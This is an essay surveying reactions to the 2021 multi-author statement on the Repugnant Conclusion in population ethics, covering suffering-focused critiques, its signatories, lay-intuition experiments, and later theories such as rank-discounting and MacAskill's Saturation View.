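Few objections concerned the content of the three agreements. One was to agreement 2, which says that the fact that many plausible principles imply the Repugnant Conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or is coherent. A commenter argued that if ethics fundamentally relies on moral intuitions, then each intuition people have to give up is a reason to be less confident in the rest and in the coherence of ethics.

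A calculation supports part of this objection. Suppose someone accepts the background assumptions of Arrhenius's theorem of 2000 and begins 95% confident in each of its six conditions. At most five of the six can be true, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 5. The person's average confidence must therefore fall to about 83% or lower, even if they have no idea which condition is false. The theorem gives a reason to doubt moral intuitions in general, as well as whichever one the person finally rejects.

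People can doubt their moral intuitions without doubting ethics itself. Intuitions about probability also conflict, and nobody concludes that probability theory is incoherent. If moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks, conflicting intuitions show only that people are unreliable judges of them. The objection is stronger against someone who thinks ethics is just our considered moral convictions, put in order. On that view, a contradiction that no acceptable revision could remove would be a contradiction in ethics itself.

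The wording of agreement 2 makes it more vulnerable than agreement 1. Agreement 1 says only that implying the conclusion is not *sufficient* grounds for rejecting a theory, whereas agreement 2 says that the conclusion's plausible sources are not *a reason* for moral doubt, which rules out even a weak reason. "Not a sufficient reason" would have been easier to defend.

### Suffering-focused objections

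Some critics think the debate wrongly assumes that happiness can make up for suffering. This objection came up on the same forum shortly before the statement appeared, when Pablo (2021), in *Spears & Budolfson, 'Repugnant conclusions'*, shared the paper in which Spears and Budolfson argue that every plausible theory implies some repugnant conclusion. The user Guillaume_Chauvat raised negative utilitarianism, one of the minimalist views on which only reducing bad things counts. On the version he had in mind, no life has welfare above zero, because satisfying a preference only removes a frustration, so Parfit's two populations could not exist.

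Spears replied that his theorem still applies formally to this version, which adds up welfare as the total view does, but on which welfare is never above zero. He added that Parfit's populations were already impossible, because some people have lived unequal lives or lives not worth living, and nobody can change that. He took this as another reason to give the Repugnant Conclusion less weight.

Another user, antimonyanthony, replied by distinguishing two kinds of impossibility. A world of only equal and happy lives is impossible because of history, but we can still learn from imagining one, since real choices about the long-term future may have a similar structure. If negative utilitarians are right, a life with positive welfare is impossible in principle. Their view also never recommends anything like the Very Repugnant Conclusion, but the total view can. This is a good answer to Spears,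 and Parfit had already made a similar point about imaginary cases.

The philosopher Simon Knutsson develops the same line of thought at length in *Answers in population ethics were published long ago* (2024). He maintains that there is no such thing as positive welfare, that adding beings never makes an outcome better in itself, and that the best possible population size is zero. He thinks that other philosophers had published most of the right answers by the 1990s. One was Clark Wolf, who ranked outcomes first by how much misery they contain and used other principles only to break ties. Another was Christoph Fehige, who compared a life with every preference satisfied to a full barrel, which can be made less full but not fuller.

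On this view, the impossibility theorems are unconvincing. Four of Arrhenius's six theorems assume that higher welfare for people who are already happy can make up for someone else's negative welfare. Knutsson rejects one such condition, which is part of the theorem of 2000. He points out that, according to Arrhenius, a more general version of this condition implies, by transitivity, that enough very happy people can compensate for any number of terrible lives. The remaining two theorems compare higher and lower levels of positive welfare, which Knutsson thinks do not exist.

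Knutsson's view implies that an empty world is at least as good as any other, which most philosophers would reject. Parfit treated a similar implication as a refutation, while Knutsson calls it correct, and the two sides have no shared premises left with which to settle the disagreement.

Knutsson also offers a social explanation for the state of the field. People who think population ethics is largely solved have little reason to write a dissertation on it, so those who publish tend to find it unsolved or want to promote a view because they think vast amounts of future welfare depend on it. Authors then have to satisfy reviewers, which is easier if they share the reviewers' intuitions. Knutsson considers the Very Repugnant Conclusion a stronger objection to the total view than the Repugnant Conclusion. He accuses several introductory works, including books by Ord and William MacAskill, of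 promoting the total view by presenting the Repugnant Conclusion as the main objection and omitting the stronger one or mentioning it only in notes.

He also says he was encouraged to follow non-public guidelines on what to write, in exchange for likely funding. According to him, Nick Beckstead wrote one of the documents, MacAskill and Ord were among those who endorsed it, and the guidelines discouraged promoting the idea that the future will probably be bad. The essay does not include a response from them.

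Beckstead, MacAskill and Ord signed the 2021 statement, but Knutsson never discusses it. He criticizes the field, and he speaks well of two other signatories, Broome and Tännsjö. His account of self-selection is plausible, but he offers no data on who enters the field or why. It is also hard to reconcile with the field's history, since researchers spent decades trying to avoid an implication of the total view. Selection can work in the other direction too, and Knutsson wrote the essay while working part-time for the Center for Reducing Suffering. But concern about the tone of MacAskill's book extends beyond Knutsson's allies. In a 2023 review for *Utilitas*, Michael Plant found *What We Owe the Future* "uncomfortably polemical" at times.

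Knutsson could accept agreement 1 without giving up any of his views. If no life has positive welfare, there are no populations of very good lives, so the Repugnant Conclusion is trivially true and his own view implies it. A signatory could also still treat the Very Repugnant Conclusion as a decisive objection to the total view.

### Later replies

MacAskill cited the statement in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) as a reason not to reject the total view automatically. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, objected in *Book Review* (2022). "I hate to disagree with twenty-nine philosophers", he wrote, but he had never found such arguments convincing. After retelling the mere addition argument, he said he would refuse the first addition, even though it looks better in itself.

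Refusing is a decision about what to do, and it leaves open whether the second population is better than the first, which an axiology is supposed to settle. Alexander does state one principle, that creating people with positive but below-average welfare is neutral to slightly bad. If it is even slightly bad, and these small amounts add up, his principle implies the Sadistic Conclusion. *Population Ethics Meets Genetic Enhancement*, an essay by one of his critics, reports that he later acknowledged a comment describing problems with his view. He had already written that he would switch to other axioms if someone proved that his had terrible implications. This conflicts directly with agreement 1, because he treats a sufficiently bad implication as enough to reject any set of principles.

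Academic philosophers and economists have mostly cited the statement rather than disputed it. The Australian National University's research portal lists 41 Scopus citations for it. There appears to be no journal article or book devoted to rebutting it, although some of the works that cite it may disagree in passing. The lack of rebuttals is weak evidence of agreement, because refuting agreement 1 would require showing that the Repugnant Conclusion outweighs every possible merit of a theory, and most opponents of the total view don't need to prove anything so strong. They can also keep looking for theories that avoid the conclusion. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025), an economics paper that cites the statement, states that aim in its title.

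## Who signed, and does the statement show opinion moving towards the total view?

The 29 signatures seem to be stronger evidence of expert opinion than the lack of rebuttals, but how strong depends on who signed and what they had already argued.

### The 29 authors

Budolfson, Spears, Johan Gustafsson and Stéphane Zuber led the work, according to CPLB, the Rutgers bioethics centre. The published names run in reverse alphabetical order, from Zuber to Geir Asheim, so readers can't tell from the usual citation, "Zuber et al.", who contributed most. In a February 2021 working paper, Spears and Stefánsson cited the unpublished draft with the four organisers' names first.

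About sixteen of the signatories were academic philosophers in 2021 and about nine were economists. Diane Coffey is a demographer. The other three worked outside universities: Alexander Berger and Nick Beckstead at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation in San Francisco, and Michelle Hutchinson at 80,000 Hours, an Oxford organisation that gives advice on careers that do good. Many of the academics came from a few places:

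- **Oxford:** John Broome, Lisa Forsberg, Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Christian Tarsney.
- **Stockholm:** Torbjörn Tännsjö at Stockholm University, and Tim Campbell, Gustafsson, Spears and Orri Stefánsson, who all had posts at the Institute for Futures Studies.
- **Paris:** Zuber and Marc Fleurbaey at the Paris School of Economics, and Marcus Pivato at CY Cergy Paris University.

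The rest held posts as far apart as Oslo, Canberra and Tokyo. But many of the 29 signatories work together, so their judgements are not all independent. MacAskill and Ord also helped to found effective altruism, the movement that includes Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours.

Many signatories had already argued for their view in print. Signatories wrote or co-wrote 11 of the 20 works in Zuber and colleagues' reference list. Arrhenius, Huemer and Roberts, whose work also supports the statement's arguments, did not sign. This does not show that they disagreed, since nobody has published a list of who was asked.

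### What had the signatories argued before?

Philosophers and economists often work out the consequences of theories they do not hold. Spears and Stefánsson list Ng, Pivato, and Asheim and Zuber among those who have proposed or investigated variable-value views, but warn that not all of them endorsed the views they explored. For ten signatories, the table distinguishes between endorsing a view and exploring it.

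| Signatory | Relevant work | Attitude to the Repugnant Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ng | Impossibility proof, 1989 | Accepts it |
| Tännsjö | Articles of 2002 and 2020 | Accepts it |
| Broome | *Weighing Lives*, 2004 | Accepts a version of it as unintuitive but tolerable |
| Asheim and Zuber | Joint article on rank-discounting, 2014 | Defend a view that escapes it |
| Pivato | Article on rank-additive views, 2020 | Analyses a family of theories, which is not an endorsement |
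| Fleurbaey | Article with Bertil Tungodden, 2010 | Discusses when many small gains outweigh a large loss, a related but separate question |
| Greaves | Survey of population ethics, 2017 | Sets out the rival theories, which is not an endorsement |
| MacAskill | Book of 2022 and draft paper of 2026 | Sees fairly strong arguments for the total view, but now proposes a view that avoids the conclusion |
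| Spears | Theorem with Budolfson, 2021 | Argues that every plausible theory implies something similar |

The signatories therefore include both defenders of the conclusion and people who have tried to escape it, such as Zuber, who wrote the 2014 article *Escaping the repugnant conclusion* with Asheim.

Their view, rank-discounted utilitarianism, ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person less weight than the one before. In its simplest form, the welfare of the person at rank *r* is multiplied by β^*r*, where β is a number between 0 and 1. If everyone has welfare *u*, the weighted sum can never exceed *u*β/(1 − β), however many people there are. If β is 0.9, this limit is 9*u*. Ten billion people with welfare 100 then have a total value of almost exactly 900, while a population with welfare 1 has a value below 9, whatever its size.

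Spears and Stefánsson, both signatories, argue that this escape fails once β has a realistic value. They imagine adding a professor in a rich country, whose life is better than 97.5% of lives today. About 182 million people are better off than the professor, and the addition moves each of them up a rank, which reduces their weight. For the addition not to make the world worse, β must be greater than 0.99999995, even if those 182 million are only very slightly better off. With β that high, about 1.026 million people at 0.01 are better than 100 people at 100. The total view needs just over a million, so the two views hardly differ in this case.

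A defender of rank-discounting can reply that β may be lower and that adding the professor would make the world worse. That is hard to accept, but because of the ceiling, the theory still avoids the Repugnant Conclusion as Parfit stated it, for large enough populations. Two co-signatories can thus disagree with Asheim and Zuber about whether their theory succeeds, while all four agree that a theory need not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

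### Is expert opinion moving?

Researchers seem more willing to tolerate the Repugnant Conclusion in print. In 2008 Huemer wrote that most philosophers still rejected it because they found it repugnant. In 2021 some of the best-known researchers in population ethics declared that a theory may imply it and still be a serious candidate. This is a change in how a prominent group publicly treats the conclusion, but it is not evidence that more experts hold the total view, which the statement neither endorses nor opposes.

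The signatures don't show that anyone changed their mind either. Huemer lists eight authors who had defended the conclusion and eleven who had opposed it. Three of the defenders (Ng, Tännsjö and Broome) signed the statement, and none of the opponents did. The comparison is rough, because Parfit, one of the opponents, died in 2017 and the lists leave out younger researchers. Still, it fits better with the organisers having brought together people who already tolerated the conclusion than with their having converted its critics.

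Measuring a shift would require asking a representative sample of the field the same question at two different times. There appears to be no published survey of philosophers or population ethicists on the Repugnant Conclusion. The closest is an informal poll of Effective Altruism Forum readers by Grilo (2022), in *Confidence in the premises of the Repugnant Conclusion*. Fourteen people gave probabilities for three premises that together imply the conclusion, and the median answers were 85.5%, 90% and 98%. Only six gave a probability for the conclusion itself, with a median of 27.5%, and six volunteers from one website can't show what philosophers think.

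Later books by signatories are also ambiguous evidence of a shift towards the total view. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill derives the Repugnant Conclusion from premises he finds hard to deny. He is sympathetic to the total view, but thinks we should allow for uncertainty between theories, and suggests that doing so leads to something like a critical-level view with a low critical level. Schliesser (2023), in *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*, quotes him as writing that population ethics has shaped his worldview more than any other area of moral philosophy Parfit opened up. *What We Owe the Future* brought a defence of the total view to a much wider audience, but it is one author's argument.

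Spears and the economist Michael Geruso argue in *After the Spike* (2025) against letting the world's population keep shrinking after it peaks. A reader can agree with them without accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. Critical-level and variable-value views can also favour a future with more good lives, and preferring a stable population to a shrinking one does not require trading excellent lives for drab ones.

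### What do people outside the field think?

The best evidence on lay intuitions comes from *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), which reports nine online experiments with 5,776 participants in the United States. In the one closest to the Repugnant Conclusion, participants compared a civilisation of 1,000 people with a larger one whose members were less happy. The happiness scale ran from −100 to +100. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (the smaller civilisation was definitely better) to 7 (the larger one was definitely better), with 4 meaning equally good. The researchers told some participants to follow their first reaction and others to think hard.

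| Larger civilisation, compared with 1,000 people at 100 | Its total welfare, as a multiple of the smaller one's | Mean answer, first reaction | Mean answer, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at 50 | 500 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 500,000 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

People would accept a small loss of happiness for a much larger population, but not a loss of half. At a happiness level of 50, making the larger population 10,000 times bigger hardly changed their answers. Caviola and colleagues infer that people would probably also prefer the small civilisation to an enormous one at +1, as Parfit expected. The inference is reasonable, because people who reject the trade at 50 have even more reason to reject it at 1, but the researchers did not test lives that were barely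 worth living.

The same experiment somewhat supports the suspicion that people misjudge lives near zero. After reading an explanation of the scale, 159 of the 622 people recruited could not correctly say how someone at level 0 would feel, including 96 who thought that such a person would be extremely unhappy. The researchers left these 159 people out of the main analysis, but found the same pattern when they included them. Someone who thinks that level 0 means extreme unhappiness would probably think a life at +1 is terrible, and so would reject the Repugnant Conclusion for the wrong reason.

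Another experiment, with 482 participants, tested the first step of Parfit's mere addition argument. One civilisation had 1,000 people at a happiness level of 100. The other had the same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 at level 10, who lived so far away that the two groups would never meet. Participants tended to prefer the smaller civilisation, with a mean rating of 2.71 on first reaction and 3.39 after reflection. Yet when Caviola and colleagues asked the same participants in general terms about adding people who were happy, but less happy than average, they tended to call it good.

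Participants who saw the unhappy version compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at −100 with one that had the same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 at −90. They tended to prefer the larger one, presumably because its average was higher. Almost nobody who works on population ethics would agree that adding 1,000 people in near-maximal suffering is an improvement. If people reach that answer because they care about the average, it is hard to treat the same concern as good evidence against mere addition when the people are happy.

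Reflection moved answers towards the total view in both experiments, but it did not make people favour the total view's answer when the larger civilisation was at 50. These results therefore give only limited support to the claim that careful thought undermines the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion.

In a study published in 2020, Spears asked people whether a child's future happiness is a reason to have the child. Many philosophers accept a procreation asymmetry, the view that the prospect of a miserable life is a reason against creating someone but the prospect of a happy life is no reason in favour. Participants read about a couple with two children who were undecided about having a third, and classified possible facts about the child as ethical reasons for, ethical reasons against or irrelevant. In samples of 232 and 186 people, about 74% and 75% counted a very happy life as a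 reason to have the child and a very bad life as a reason not to. Only 12.5% and 15.1% gave answers that fit the asymmetry.

Aaron (2022) argues in *Reply to Spears's ‘The Asymmetry of Population Ethics’* that other factors could explain these answers. A joyful child might make the rest of the family happier. The couple may have feared that the child would be ill, in which case the good news removes a reason against having the child but doesn't add a reason in favour. Happiness might also make up for the bad parts of a life without being a reason to create it. The questionnaire had no separate category for these views, so people who held them might well have chosen "reason for". Aaron also points out that in Spears's other experiments, which used a scale of life quality from 0 to 10, no more than about 47% counted even the best life as a reason to have the child.

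In *Reply to Aaron*, Spears (2022) accepts that the true share is almost certainly not any of the numbers in his paper. But he replies that defenders of the asymmetry rely on it being intuitive, and that a belief that only a very sophisticated questionnaire can isolate is hardly a shared intuition that comes before theory. This is a good reply to anyone who says that everybody finds the asymmetry obvious, but it does not support the figure of three-quarters.

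Neither side's results settle much about the Repugnant Conclusion. If people see a reason to create a happy child, that counts against views that deny there is one. But someone can welcome one more very happy child and still think that no number of drab lives could be better than ten billion excellent ones.

### Do researchers still try to avoid the conclusion?

Researchers do try to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, though often as one aim among several. In *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, the economist Norihito Sakamoto takes no side on whether theories should avoid the conclusion, but he constructs a ranking that does. It adds a measure of total welfare that can never exceed a fixed ceiling to the geometric mean of everyone's welfare, which drops to zero if anyone is at or below zero. A vast population at 0.1 gains almost nothing from the geometric mean, so a small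 population with very high welfare can beat it.

A drawback of Sakamoto's ranking is that adding one person with welfare of exactly zero to a world of blissful people reduces its geometric mean to zero. If total welfare was already near the ceiling, no increase in the others' happiness can make up for that. Sakamoto also proves that any ranking that allows such compensation and meets his other conditions must imply either the Repugnant Conclusion or the Sadistic Conclusion. He does not regard his own ranking as an acceptable solution.

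In a 2023 exchange in *Utilitas*, researchers did not treat the Repugnant Conclusion as a decisive objection. Kalle Grill proposed valuing future populations by taking the average welfare of the people born in each period and adding up the averages. Grill acknowledges that this view implies the Repugnant Conclusion, because it ranks 1,001 generations averaging 0.1 above a single generation averaging 100. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) mention this implication but base their argument against the view on other problems.

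Tarsney and colleagues' main objection to Grill's view uses three people. In the first outcome, two people with welfare of 21 and 31 are born in the first period and one with 11 in the second, so the averages are 26 and 11 and their sum is 37. In the second outcome, everyone is worse off by 1 and the person who had 21 is born in the second period instead, so the averages are 30 and 15 and their sum is 45. Grill's view ranks the second outcome higher, although it is worse for everyone. Tarsney and colleagues call this problem decisive, while they list the Repugnant Conclusion as a weakness that Grill's view shares with the total view. Tarsney and Spears both signed the 2021 statement, so the exchange shows two signatories applying it, but it doesn't show that the rest of the field has followed.

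MacAskill has meanwhile gone back to looking for Theory X. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft he wrote while working with Tarsney, starts from the idea that variety is valuable in itself. The view can be pictured as a map on which every possible kind of experience has a place. Each good experience lights up its own place and the area nearby, but no place can get brighter than a fixed limit, so near-copies of the same experience add less and less. The value of a world is the total light from its good experiences minus a matching total for its bad ones. MacAskill assumes that barely good experiences can light only a small part of the map, so a world with enough varied and excellent experiences is better than a world with only barely good ones, however many there are.

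He acknowledges choosing this assumption partly because it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Paolo Lammens, commenting on MacAskill's *The Saturation View* (2026), called the assumption an ad hoc patch, since barely good lives might come in more varieties than excellent ones. Another reader, Tobias Häberli, objected that, on this view, one more person's torture would make a world hardly any worse if it already contained enough similar torture. MacAskill himself finds the view's implications for some very bad worlds hard to accept.

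None of this contradicts his signature, because the statement leaves open whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable. He also wants to solve other problems, including how to compare infinite populations and whether a tiny chance of a vast good can outweigh a good that is certain. But a signatory who had moved firmly to the total view would have little reason to design a rival to it.

The choice between these theories matters most when the future population is very large. On the total view, every added good life counts in full, so a future with a thousand times as many equally good lives is a thousand times as valuable. A small reduction in extinction risk can therefore be worth more than large benefits to people alive now. On a variable-value view that caps the sum, such as rank-discounting, further lives of the same quality eventually add almost nothing.
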